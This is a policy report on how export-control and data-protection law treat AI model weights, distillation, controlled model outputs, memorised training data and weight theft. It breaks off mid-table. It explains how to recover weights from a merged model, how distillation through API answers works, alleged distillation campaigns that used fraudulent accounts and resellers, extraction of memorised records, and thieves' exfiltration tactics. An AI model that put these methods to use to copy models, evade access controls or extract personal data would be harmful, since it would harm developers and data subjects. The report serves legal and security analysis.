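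Merged models are harder to classify. A developer merges two models by combining their weights, often by averaging them, which usually works only if both models descend from the same base. If a weight is 0.8 in an American model and 0.4 in a French one, the average is 0.6. Nobody can work out the American weight from 0.6 alone, but anyone who also has the French model can calculate 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, and can do the same for every other weight. If the French model is open, anyone who knows how the two were merged can recover the American weights from the merged file, which is a good reason to treat that file as a copy. The 2025 note mentioned "other techniques" but did not name merging.

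### American content in a foreign model

The EAR usually apply a percentage test to foreign products that contain American content. Under section 734.4, a product is subject to the regulations if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations such as Cuba. Content counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence for that destination. Lawyers call a smaller share de minimis, meaning too small to matter, but for some sensitive items any amount makes the product subject to the regulations.

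An American chatbot's weights are EAR99, so for most destinations they are not controlled content. The test matters for weights like the radar network's. Suppose an American company licenses those weights, worth $10 million, to a French radar maker, which retrains them and sells the new file to a customer in India. Sending the American file directly to India would have required an export licence.

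- If the French company charges $50 million: 10 ÷ 50 = 20%, so the EAR do not apply
- If it charges $30 million: 10 ÷ 30 ≈ 33%, so they do

The two files are identical, and the cheaper one needs an American licence.

Prices can have this effect on an aircraft too, but an aircraft maker has invoices for its American parts. Developers of closed models rarely sell their weights, so there is often no market price to use. It is also unclear how much of a retrained model is American. Fine-tuning can slightly change every number in the file, so if only unchanged numbers count as American, none may remain. Measured by training compute, the same file might be 99% American, though the customer may be paying mainly for the French company's data. Value is also a poor measure of danger, because a retrained model can keep all of the original's controlled performance whatever the seller charges.

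The regulations limit abuse in two ways. Under an interpretive provision, American technology keeps its origin when someone abroad redraws, uses or consults it, or mixes it with other technology, unless the de minimis rule excludes the result. A company must also report its calculation to BIS before relying on that exclusion for mixed technology. BIS used no percentages in its foreign direct product rule for weights, which depended on the machines used for training. EU and British law have no de minimis rule of this kind because they generally do not control foreign products on the basis of their European content.

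### How distillation works

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer without access to the teacher's weights would do it roughly like this:

1. Write a large number of prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs in code.
2. Send them to the teacher through an API and save the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
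3. Discard the bad answers, for example by running the code.
4. Train the student to make the remaining answers more likely.

In the last step, the training program penalises the student −ln(p) for each token, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher produced. If p is 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the penalty, which falls to 0.51 if p rises to 0.6. Over billions of tokens, the student learns to respond much as the teacher does. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use those grades as rewards in further training.

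None of the numbers in the student's file come from the teacher's. The student can have a different architecture and far fewer weights. The data that crosses the border is also small. Suppose a developer collects 16 million answers that average 2,000 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes of text:

- 16 million × 8 kilobytes = 128 gigabytes

That is about 6% of the size of a 2-terabyte weight file. The student model still needs ordinary training first, which takes a lot of computing power, but it can acquire skills that the teacher's developer spent heavily to produce.

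An export control on weights does not cover distillation, because the teacher model's weights are not transferred. BIS tried to address distillation in 4E091 by counting the teacher's training operations toward the student's total in some cases. That rule would have been hard to apply to a Chinese laboratory distilling an American model, because the laboratory would not know how much compute the American developer had used. The entry also stopped applying once a developer published its weights, as Moonshot and Z.AI generally do.

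The American government could also argue that giving access to a model releases its technology, but this fits poorly with BIS's own guidance. Or it could rely on the interpretive provision about technology that someone abroad "consults". A student model does depend on answers from an American model, but the government would first have to show that those answers were controlled technology, and most of them are ordinary text and code.

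### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

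| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for under 1%. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

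Anthropic says it identified the laboratories through internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published totals and examples but not the underlying records, and it competes with these laboratories and supports export controls. Chinese documents provide strong evidence of the general practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that they show increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. This does not confirm Anthropic's numbers for any one company.

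The White House took up the accusation in April in a memo from Michael Kratsios to the heads of federal agencies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk puts the alleged scale at billions of tokens across millions of interactions since late 2024.

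The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies did not allege that Beijing directed the campaigns, but wrote that they ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web reasonably objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never find out.

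China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) adds that the advisory provided no evidence. The ministry has a point about the technique, which Anthropic calls widely used and legitimate. But the reply does not address the fake accounts and resellers, which are the more serious part of the accusation.

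People disagree about how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. Uren reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI did not think distillation could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a view that deserves some weight because it runs against his employer's interest. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with Z.AI's plans who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next flagship model. Both accounts could be right, since distillation can speed up a laboratory's work without accounting for all of its models' performance.

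The American government has mostly responded to distillation with warnings. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had put no Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over it. Companies have done more. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

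A listing might have some effect on distillation, because an American company would need a licence to send even EAR99 technology to most listed companies, and answers that a laboratory uses to develop its next model are arguably technology for developing a product. A laboratory that already conceals its identity by using resellers would evade that requirement the same way, but it and its resellers would risk penalties for breaking export law as well as a ban for breaking Anthropic's terms.

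### When an answer is itself controlled

A model's answer may need an export licence even when its weight file does not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law already controls some answers. The EAR define technology, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military items, define technical data, by what the information is for, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. A detailed schematic of a missile's guidance system is equally useful to a foreign army whether it comes from a person or a chatbot.

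Researchers at the Law Reform Institute tested the idea with an expert who had previously classified items for the State Department. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to get round safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The researchers did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, and they withheld the categories for security reasons, so outsiders can't check the classifications. The test shows that the problem exists, but gives little indication of how common it is.

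Just Security concludes that when a user in China receives a controlled answer, the exporter is the company that runs the model and gives the user access. The EAR define an exporter as the person with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item, and a provider decides who gets an account and which requests to block. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the company could still be liable if a user tricked the model.

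This conclusion appears to conflict with BIS's 2009 opinion that a cloud provider is not normally the exporter of its customers' results. But a chatbot's provider supplies knowledge as well as computing power, whereas those cloud customers ran their own calculations.

Just Security gives three reasons why a model's output may be controlled even though models learn largely from public text and neither set of rules controls public information. First, a model can combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published. Second, the ITAR exempt only information that reached the public through particular channels, such as bookshops and libraries, so a fact from a website may not qualify. Third, an answer to one user is not a publication.

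The reply about combining facts is the most convincing. If a model explains how radar works, its answer repeats textbooks and needs no licence. But if it uses several papers to work out tolerances that none of them gives, and a factory needs those tolerances to reach a controlled frequency, the answer may be new technology that meets the "required" test. The point about individual answers is weaker, because repeating a published fact in private does not make it unpublished.

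Providers can't easily sort answers in this way. An expert may need hours to classify one, and whether it needs a licence depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can misstate. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export if a South African reads it in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. Blocking every technical subject on the control lists would make the models far less useful to ordinary engineers. Just Security therefore argues that the government should concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and consider what foreign models can already produce.

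The problem is easier to manage inside a laboratory. Foreign employees may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, but their employer knows who they are. It can log their use and screen their access under a technology control plan, as universities and defence companies already do.

### The same cases in Europe and China

The table assumes that the original weights need a licence. Entries in italics are inferences from the general rules, and the others are based on a legal text or an official draft.

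| What leaves the country | United States | EU and UK | China (draft catalogue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Controlled, wherever it goes next | Controlled on export | Restricted |
| Quantised copy | *Controlled; BIS said so in 2025 for foreign-made weights* | *Controlled if it keeps the listed performance* | *Restricted; rounding leaves the parameter count unchanged* |
| Fine-tuned copy | *Controlled if it keeps the listed performance; a foreign version also faces the test of value* | *Controlled if it keeps the listed performance* | *Restricted if it still meets a threshold* |
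| Merged model | *Probably treated like a copy* | *Controlled if it keeps the listed performance* | *Restricted if it meets a threshold* |
| Distilled model | *Judged on its own performance* | *Judged on its own performance* | *Free if it meets no threshold* |
| Single answer | *Controlled if it is controlled technology or technical data* | *Controlled if it is listed technology* | *Possibly controlled as technical data under the Export Control Law* |

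In the EU, the exporter of technology sent electronically is the person who decides to transmit it. A French chatbot provider could argue that it never decided to send a reply containing controlled technology, because it doesn't choose individual replies. A court might well reject that argument, since the company chose to automate its replies and could have filtered them.

China's tolerance of distillation could weaken its own export controls. A laboratory in Shanghai would need a licence to send a restricted model's weights to a company in Singapore. But if selling API access is not a technology export, as Yuyuan Tantian holds, the company could open an account, collect millions of the model's answers and train its own model on them without a Chinese licence.

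## Weights and training data under data-transfer law

A weight file that needs no export licence may still be illegal to send abroad under data-transfer law. That law applies most clearly to training data. It applies to weights only if they count as personal data, which depends mainly on whether anyone can extract training records from the model.

### How training data may cross a border

| Law | Who or what it protects | Barred destinations | Do the transfer rules mention model training? |
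|---|---|---|---|
| US: Justice Department rule (28 CFR Part 202) | Americans' sensitive data in bulk; data on government staff and sensitive sites in any amount | Six countries, and companies and people tied to them | Yes, in worked examples |
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Mainly people whose data an organisation in the EU handles | None | No |
| EU: Data Act | Non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU | None | No |
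| UK: its own GDPR, as amended in 2025 | Mainly people whose data an organisation in the UK handles | None | No |
| China: Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law | People in China; "important" and "core" data | None by name | No |

The American rule took effect in April 2025. Under the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), data count as "bulk" once a foreign party's dealings with an American company over 12 months involve records on more than a set number of Americans:

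- genomic data: 100 people
- fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers: 1,000 people
- health or financial records: 10,000 people
- linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number: 100,000 people

The rule covers a data set even without names. The department argues that buyers can often re-identify people by combining data sets, and that a hostile state can learn the weaknesses of a whole population even from anonymous records.

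The six countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. An American company may not sell or license bulk data to anyone based there, or to a company that is at least half-owned from there. It may hire such people, buy services from them or accept their investment only if it meets federal security requirements, commissions a yearly audit and keeps records for ten years (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026, *Act before the notice arrives*). For genomic data, even these arrangements are illegal. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison.

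The Justice Department's bulk data rule is much stricter than export control about remote access. BIS told cloud companies that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server does not export the program. The Justice Department treats access to bulk data as an export of the data, so letting a researcher in Shanghai view patient records on a server in Boston counts as exporting them, even if the researcher can't download them. The rule is more lenient about nationality. A Chinese citizen on a work visa in California is a "U.S. person" under the rule and can normally work with the records, although showing that person a controlled radar model would be a deemed export to China.

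Several of the rule's examples involve AI. A company that runs an autonomous-driving platform may not sell its cars' location data in bulk to a parent company in one of the six countries to help develop AI. A company that collects face scans to train facial-recognition software may put a resident of one of those countries in charge of the database only if the company meets the security conditions.

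The rule covers only commercial dealings. In one example, an American researcher and a colleague in one of the six countries exchange bulk genetic data for a joint paper without payment, and the rule doesn't apply. In another, the rule applies because a university there gives the American a grant that requires sharing the data. This distinction spares unpaid academic work, but it is hard to justify on security grounds because the same data reach the same kind of laboratory.

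The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data according to how well the data will be protected at the destination, and has no list of hostile states. Data can move freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate, such as Japan. For other countries, including China, the exporter normally signs standard contractual clauses with the recipient and has to check that local law will let the recipient comply with them. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data and the company had not shown that the data would have equivalent protection there. A developer that sends web text containing people's names to a training cluster in China has to make the same check.

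The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data such as machine readings. Cloud providers must take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data where that would conflict with EU or national law. The Act defines data as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, which seems broad enough to include a weight file. If so, a provider that stores a French laboratory's weights in Frankfurt must take these steps to protect them. The Act does not stop the laboratory itself from sending the weights abroad.

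Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the structure of the GDPR but changed the test that a destination for personal data must meet. Protection there must be "not materially lower" than in the UK, whereas EU courts require it to be essentially equivalent to the EU's. The British wording sounds more lenient, though it is unclear how often the two tests would give different results. The Act's only provisions on AI training require ministers to report on copyright.

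China's rules protect the state's interests as well as individuals. Under provisions of March 2024, an exporter must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it sends any of the following abroad:

- important data, meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health
- ordinary personal information on more than 1 million people in a year
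- sensitive personal information, such as health records, on more than 10,000 people in a year

In China, a standard contract or a certificate is usually enough for transfers of smaller amounts of personal information, and the smallest transfers of ordinary information need neither. A company has to treat its data as important only if the authorities have told it that the data is important or published a notice saying so. The regulator can also ban transfers to particular foreign organisations. China and the United States both set the threshold for health records at 10,000 people, but the American rule concerns six countries, while the Chinese assessment applies to every destination.

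### Training data as a controlled item

Some training data can also fall under export control, as technology. Whether a data set is "required" for a listed item depends on how developers have prepared it. Raw data usually enable very little, as SIPRI points out. Developers structure and label them, discard what they don't need and add altered copies to enlarge the set, and each step can make the intended purpose clearer.

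For example, 40,000 infrared photographs of ordinary traffic would not need a licence. A company might then label every vehicle by type, keep only the views from above, add simulated smoke and sell the set to a maker of missile seekers, the parts that find and follow a target. If the seeker reaches its controlled performance only after training on that set, the data probably meet the "required" test, even if another set would have worked as well. A general-purpose set that the same maker buys off the shelf is much harder to control.

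Data-transfer law would not cover the infrared photographs, because the American rule excludes data that do not relate to an individual, including trade secrets, and the GDPR covers only information about people. Export control does not normally cover patient records. Both bodies of law could apply to, for example, a labelled set of dissidents' faces prepared for a covert surveillance system.

China connects weights and training data more directly. Its Data Security Law provides for export controls on data that are controlled items. The commerce ministry's October 2026 draft would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category, so the status of the data would carry over to the model. Global Times quotes Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry portal, describing the tiered treatment of models as a way to link regulation with end use.

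This approach is easier to apply because officials don't have to test what the model reveals, but it could also ban the export of a model that reveals nothing. It is unclear how much core data a model must have learned from for the ban to apply. On a literal reading, one file of core data among trillions of words would be enough.

### How a model memorises

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. Usually many continuations are plausible, but if the model has memorised a passage, it gives nearly all the probability to the continuation in its training data.

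Suppose the training data contain the invented record "Ana Ruiz, born 3 May 1961, takes warfarin for a clot in the left leg", and a user types the words up to "takes". A model that has learned only general medicine might give warfarin a probability of 2%, because it is one common drug among many. A model that has memorised the record might give it 99%, and do the same for each token after that. For a passage of 20 tokens, the chance of reproducing the whole text is:

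- at 99% for each token: 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82
- at 30% for each token: 0.3^20 ≈ 0.000000000035

The first model repeats the passage about four times in five, and the second almost never does. The first model holds the passage as information spread across many weights that it also uses for other things, so the passage appears as text nowhere in its weight file. Models memorise a text more readily if it occurs many times in their training data, so they are more likely to memorise a famous song than a medical record that appears once.

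### Whether weights are personal data

If weights contain personal data, sending the file abroad is a transfer of those data, with all the checks that the GDPR requires. Ireland's authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national privacy authorities sit, whether a trained model can be personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model has to pass two tests, and the likelihood in each must be insignificant:

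- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
- that ordinary queries would produce such data, whether or not the user intended it

National authorities apply these tests case by case, considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. They look at the developer's documents, such as records of how it filtered the training data and how well the model resisted attempts to extract that data.

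Whether a model contains personal data also affects whoever receives it. If it does, a company that deploys another developer's model should check that the developer trained it lawfully. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* notes that a provider could do this check only with considerable effort. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of a truly anonymous model, even if its training broke the law.

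Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information had taken the opposite view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which concludes that language models store no personal data. The paper's example is the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). A model splits the name into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and learns, for instance, that "ller" often follows "Mü". The commissioner considers that a fact about German, not about a person, unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number, whose function is to point to a particular device or car and so to its owner.

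This argument would seem to exclude ordinary computer files from personal data too. A personnel file on a disk is also stored as codes for single characters, none of which is about anybody. It is personal data because a computer can put the characters back in order, and a model that has memorised a sentence can do the same. The commissioner replies that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key restores the complete training set. That is true, but one patient's diagnosis is personal data even if the other 99,999 records in the set are lost.

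The commissioner's other argument is that extracting personal data from a model takes too much effort. Under EU case law, information identifies a person only if someone could make the connection lawfully and without disproportionate effort. According to the paper, extraction typically takes a targeted attack by experts, who need the original training data to confirm that a result is real and who may be breaking German law. This argument is better, especially for a hosted chatbot with filters, but it is weaker for a weight file because the recipient can remove the safeguards and try as many prompts as it likes. A person whose real diagnosis appears in an answer is also worse off even if the user cannot confirm it.

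Denmark's authority had also compared a model to a statistical report, which contains only aggregated conclusions. The comparison fits a small model that predicts the average length of a hospital stay, but fits less well for one that can repeat a paragraph word for word. The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position, describing the prompt as the key to identification. Whether weights are personal data then depends on whether anyone is likely to use a prompt that would identify someone in a particular application. On this view, the same weights could be personal data in a research laboratory but not in a company that uses the model to sort invoices.

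*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that personal data keep their legal status after publication. A model trained only on web pages can therefore raise the same issue under the GDPR. The American rule, however, excludes data that are lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media.

On extraction, however, the Justice Department's approach resembles the EDPB's. In one of its examples, the American subsidiary of a company in one of the six countries trains a chatbot on Americans' sensitive data and sells subscriptions worldwide. The chatbot can reproduce the health records it was trained on. The subsidiary breaks the rule by selling a subscription to its parent, because it knew or should have known that the parent could use the chatbot to obtain the records. CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* reproduces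 a second example that is closer to a transfer of weights. A subsidiary also breaks the rule when it licenses an algorithm from a gambling company and passes it to its foreign parent so that the parent can recover the training data.

Baker Donelson's *DOJ Final Rule Applies to Anonymized, Pseudonymized, and De-Identified Data* warns that companies should also check tools trained on de-identified data before licensing them. Proper anonymisation would take a European developer's training data outside the GDPR's transfer rules, but an American developer with the same data would still have to check what its model could reveal to a Chinese customer.

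### Two courts on memorised works

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled within a week of each other on whether weights contain copies of copyright works. In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that extracting them had not required deceptive prompts. The tokens of the memorised text had probabilities "often close to 100%", according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

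OpenAI relied on the EU exception that allows copying for text and data mining. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but not memorisation in the model. The court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany, and Hogan Lovells notes that storing them as probability values made no difference. The storage order depends on where the file is, so if it is taken literally, OpenAI could comply with that part by keeping the models on servers in another country.

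The London case was about importing weights. Getty Images, a photo agency, accepted that there was no evidence that Stability AI had trained its image model, Stable Diffusion, in Britain. It therefore argued that the company had imported the weights and that they were an "infringing copy", because making them in Britain would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On 4 November the High Court accepted that an imported "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But it rejected the claim because Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, even though it learned from copies.

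The Munich and London rulings probably contradict each other less directly than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests. In the Munich case, the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word in answer to simple requests, while the London judge found that the model stored no pictures. A British court could find that a model which had memorised a song contained a copy of it, and a German court might clear a model that had memorised nothing.

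Both cases have gone to appeal. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German one as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In December 2025 the London judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", an issue she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models and intangible articles such as software" (quoted in Tobitt (2025)). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists that appeal as pending too. If Getty wins, whether a model's weights may lawfully enter Britain could depend on the origin of its training data, even if no picture can be extracted from the model. China's draft would apply a similar test to weights leaving the country.

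Neither ruling decides whether weights are personal data or technology. But the Munich findings weaken the Hamburg commissioner's factual assumption that training text can be extracted only through expert attacks, at least for texts that appear many times online.

### A hospital model sent to China

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open language model on 100,000 patients' records to predict who will need intensive care. A medical software company in Shanghai offers to buy a copy of the new weights. Before the hospital replies, its engineers enter the first half of each record to see whether the model completes the rest, and they recover real details about 400 patients. The hospital has some reason for concern, because the Hamburg commissioner accepts that fine-tuned models in particular can sometimes reproduce training data.

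If the hospital is in the United States, the EU or the UK, it does not need an export licence, because no control list covers the file and the buyer has no military links.

**The United States.** The Shanghai company is a prohibited buyer, and 100,000 health records are ten times the bulk threshold of 10,000. Selling the weights is illegal if the hospital knows or should know that the company could use them to obtain bulk data. The 400 patients in the engineers' test are far below the threshold, but that figure is only a minimum, since the company could try other prompts for years. To rely on the threshold, the hospital would need to be confident that nobody could ever recover more than 10% of the records. Asking the Justice Department for an advisory opinion or a licence would be wiser.

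The rule would probably not apply if the hospital shared the weights for a joint paper and received nothing in return, though medical privacy law still would. Work under a federal grant is also exempt. If the training records included genomic data, the threshold would fall to 100 people, so details of 400 patients would exceed it.

**The European Union.** The number of patients matters much less for a hospital in Lyon, because the GDPR has no bulk threshold. If the engineers can recover details about 400 people, the likelihood of extraction is more than insignificant, so the model is not anonymous. The hospital then needs a legal ground for disclosing health data, which the law protects especially strictly, and a way to protect the data in China.

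Standard contractual clauses fit a weight file badly. The recipient could meet their requirement to return or delete the data when the contract ends by deleting the file, but if one patient successfully demands erasure, the company cannot easily remove that patient from the weights without retraining the model. The hospital would also have to explain why Chinese law would not undermine the clauses, which TikTok failed to do. A hospital in Hamburg could cite its regulator's paper and treat the weights as free of personal data, but the EDPB has since rejected that view.

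**The United Kingdom.** A hospital in Leeds would face nearly the same steps. It could assess China against the "not materially lower" standard, but that probably wouldn't make a transfer of extractable health records lawful. The EDPB's opinion does not bind British regulators. The Getty ruling would not help the hospital much, because the model in that case stored no copies, whereas some records can evidently be extracted from the hospital's model. Ministers could also call in the sale under the National Security and Investment Act.

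**China.** The Chinese company needs no security assessment to receive the weights, because the assessment applies to data leaving China. It would not need one to send the same weights back unchanged either, since the 2024 provisions exempt foreign data processed in China without adding domestic personal information or important data. The company might instead retrain the model on data from 100,000 Chinese patients and return the retrained weights to Leeds. It would then have to pass an assessment before sending them if they count as personal information on more than 10,000 of those patients.

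Under the October draft, the company would also need an export licence for the weights if the authorities had classed the Chinese records as important data and the hospital model counted as a "large model". It would need the licence whether or not anyone could extract a record from the weights. The draft restricts large models trained on important data even if they are below its thresholds for compute and parameters.

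The hospital could avoid most of these problems by sending the open base model, its training code and instructions for preparing the records, so that the company could train on its own patients in China. No patient data would cross the border, but the company would not get what the model learned from the hospital's 100,000 records, which is what it wanted to buy. Alternatively, the hospital could retrain its own model with random noise added during training to limit how much any single record can influence the weights. That would probably make the predictions somewhat less accurate, but it would give regulators better evidence of anonymity than a test that found nothing.

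## What the law requires to keep weights from being stolen

Export control and data-transfer laws regulate people who knowingly transfer files. Thieves won't follow licensing rules, so these laws protect weights from theft only indirectly, by requiring lawful holders to take care and by penalising people who steal the files. Most direct duties to guard weights come from other laws, such as the EU's AI Act, and from developers' own policies.

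### Known thefts and leaks

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study found that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered. Meta lost control of LLaMA after sharing it with approved researchers. Mistral, a French developer, confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. Both developers had handed over the weights voluntarily, so an export licence would have covered the handover but done little to prevent the leaks.

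In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files, rather than weights, about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such secrets are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass on a valuable technique in a brief conversation.

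An outside hacker also reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentator's blog post. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, but using a hosted model does not in itself give anyone the weights.

None of these cases involved a stranger copying weights from a leading developer's own servers. This is only slightly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

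### What export law adds

American export law applies to thieves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the country "in any manner", which includes taking a stolen drive abroad. Anyone who causes a release of technology to themselves or another person, for example by using a stolen password, needs the same authorisation as an exporter. So does an employee who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unlicensed release. A wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

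However, a thief breaks these rules only where a legitimate exporter would have needed a licence. The weights of a general chatbot are now probably EAR99 and seldom need a licence, so someone who steals them and sends them to an ordinary company in France has probably committed no export offence. Prosecutors would instead rely on laws against hacking and trade-secret theft. The maximum prison sentence for stealing a trade secret is 10 years, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government.

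Classification matters more for a specialised model, such as a network built for a listed radar. Because of the deemed-export rule, the laboratory has to know who can open the file and which countries they come from. It will probably need access lists and logs, which also make it easier to catch an insider who steals the weights.

These duties can continue abroad. Suppose a French radar maker lawfully holds the American weights and wants a Brazilian member of its permanent staff to work on them in France. Even if sending the weights to Brazil would need a licence, the company can qualify for an exemption. One way to qualify is to have procedures against diversion, screen the employee for substantive contacts with arms-embargoed countries, obtain a non-disclosure agreement and keep the records for at least five years.

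The deemed-export rule is incomplete protection against theft because it depends on nationality. It does not require a laboratory to watch an American citizen who has taken a bribe. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, whatever their nationality.

### The encryption rule

American law also encourages developers to encrypt weights. Under BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, section 734.18 of the regulations, sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

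- The material is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it, so that it stays unreadable between the sender's security boundary and the recipient's, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Suppose a California company backs up its radar weights with a cloud provider in Ireland. If the company encrypts the file before upload and keeps the only key, it hasn't exported anything. If the provider also holds the key, the company fails the second condition and may need a licence. A file that only passes through a network in China still meets the fourth condition, because BIS does not treat data in transit over the internet as stored.

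A thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights cannot access the technology without the key. BIS does not treat the ability to reach the encrypted file as a release or an export. Using a stolen key to open the file can be a release, and the thief would need authorisation for it.

The exemption in section 734.18 helps less when a model is in use, because a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware. RAND's experts strongly agreed that it was the next strategic step for protecting weights, though RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. Section 734.18 covers sending, taking and storing but does not mention running a model, so the exemption may not cover a developer's use of confidential computing abroad.

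### How long it takes to steal a model

A weight file is large, which gives its owner an advantage over the owner of an ordinary trade secret. For a model that takes up 2 terabytes, the time needed to copy it depends on the connection:

- over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, which carries 1.25 gigabytes a second: 2,000 ÷ 1.25 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes
- with outgoing traffic capped at 1 gigabyte a day: 2,000 ÷ 1 = 2,000 days, or about 5.5 years

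With the cap in place, the model would probably be obsolete before the thief had copied the whole file, and the security team would have years to notice the theft.

The cap would be too low for a public chatbot. One gigabyte is about 250 million tokens at four bytes each, enough for only about 60 simultaneous conversations running all day at 50 tokens a second. A developer would therefore need to cap the system that stores the weights separately from the service that sends out answers. A thief can also halve the transfer time by rounding the weights to half as many bits, or avoid the network by removing a drive.

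Some of RAND's experts considered such limits an extremely useful defence that would interfere little with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The first view is more convincing for storage systems, where few people need to move the whole file, and the second for development work, where researchers constantly copy checkpoints between machines.

### RAND's five security levels

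RAND's study describes 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It sorts defences into levels by the attackers they are likely to stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
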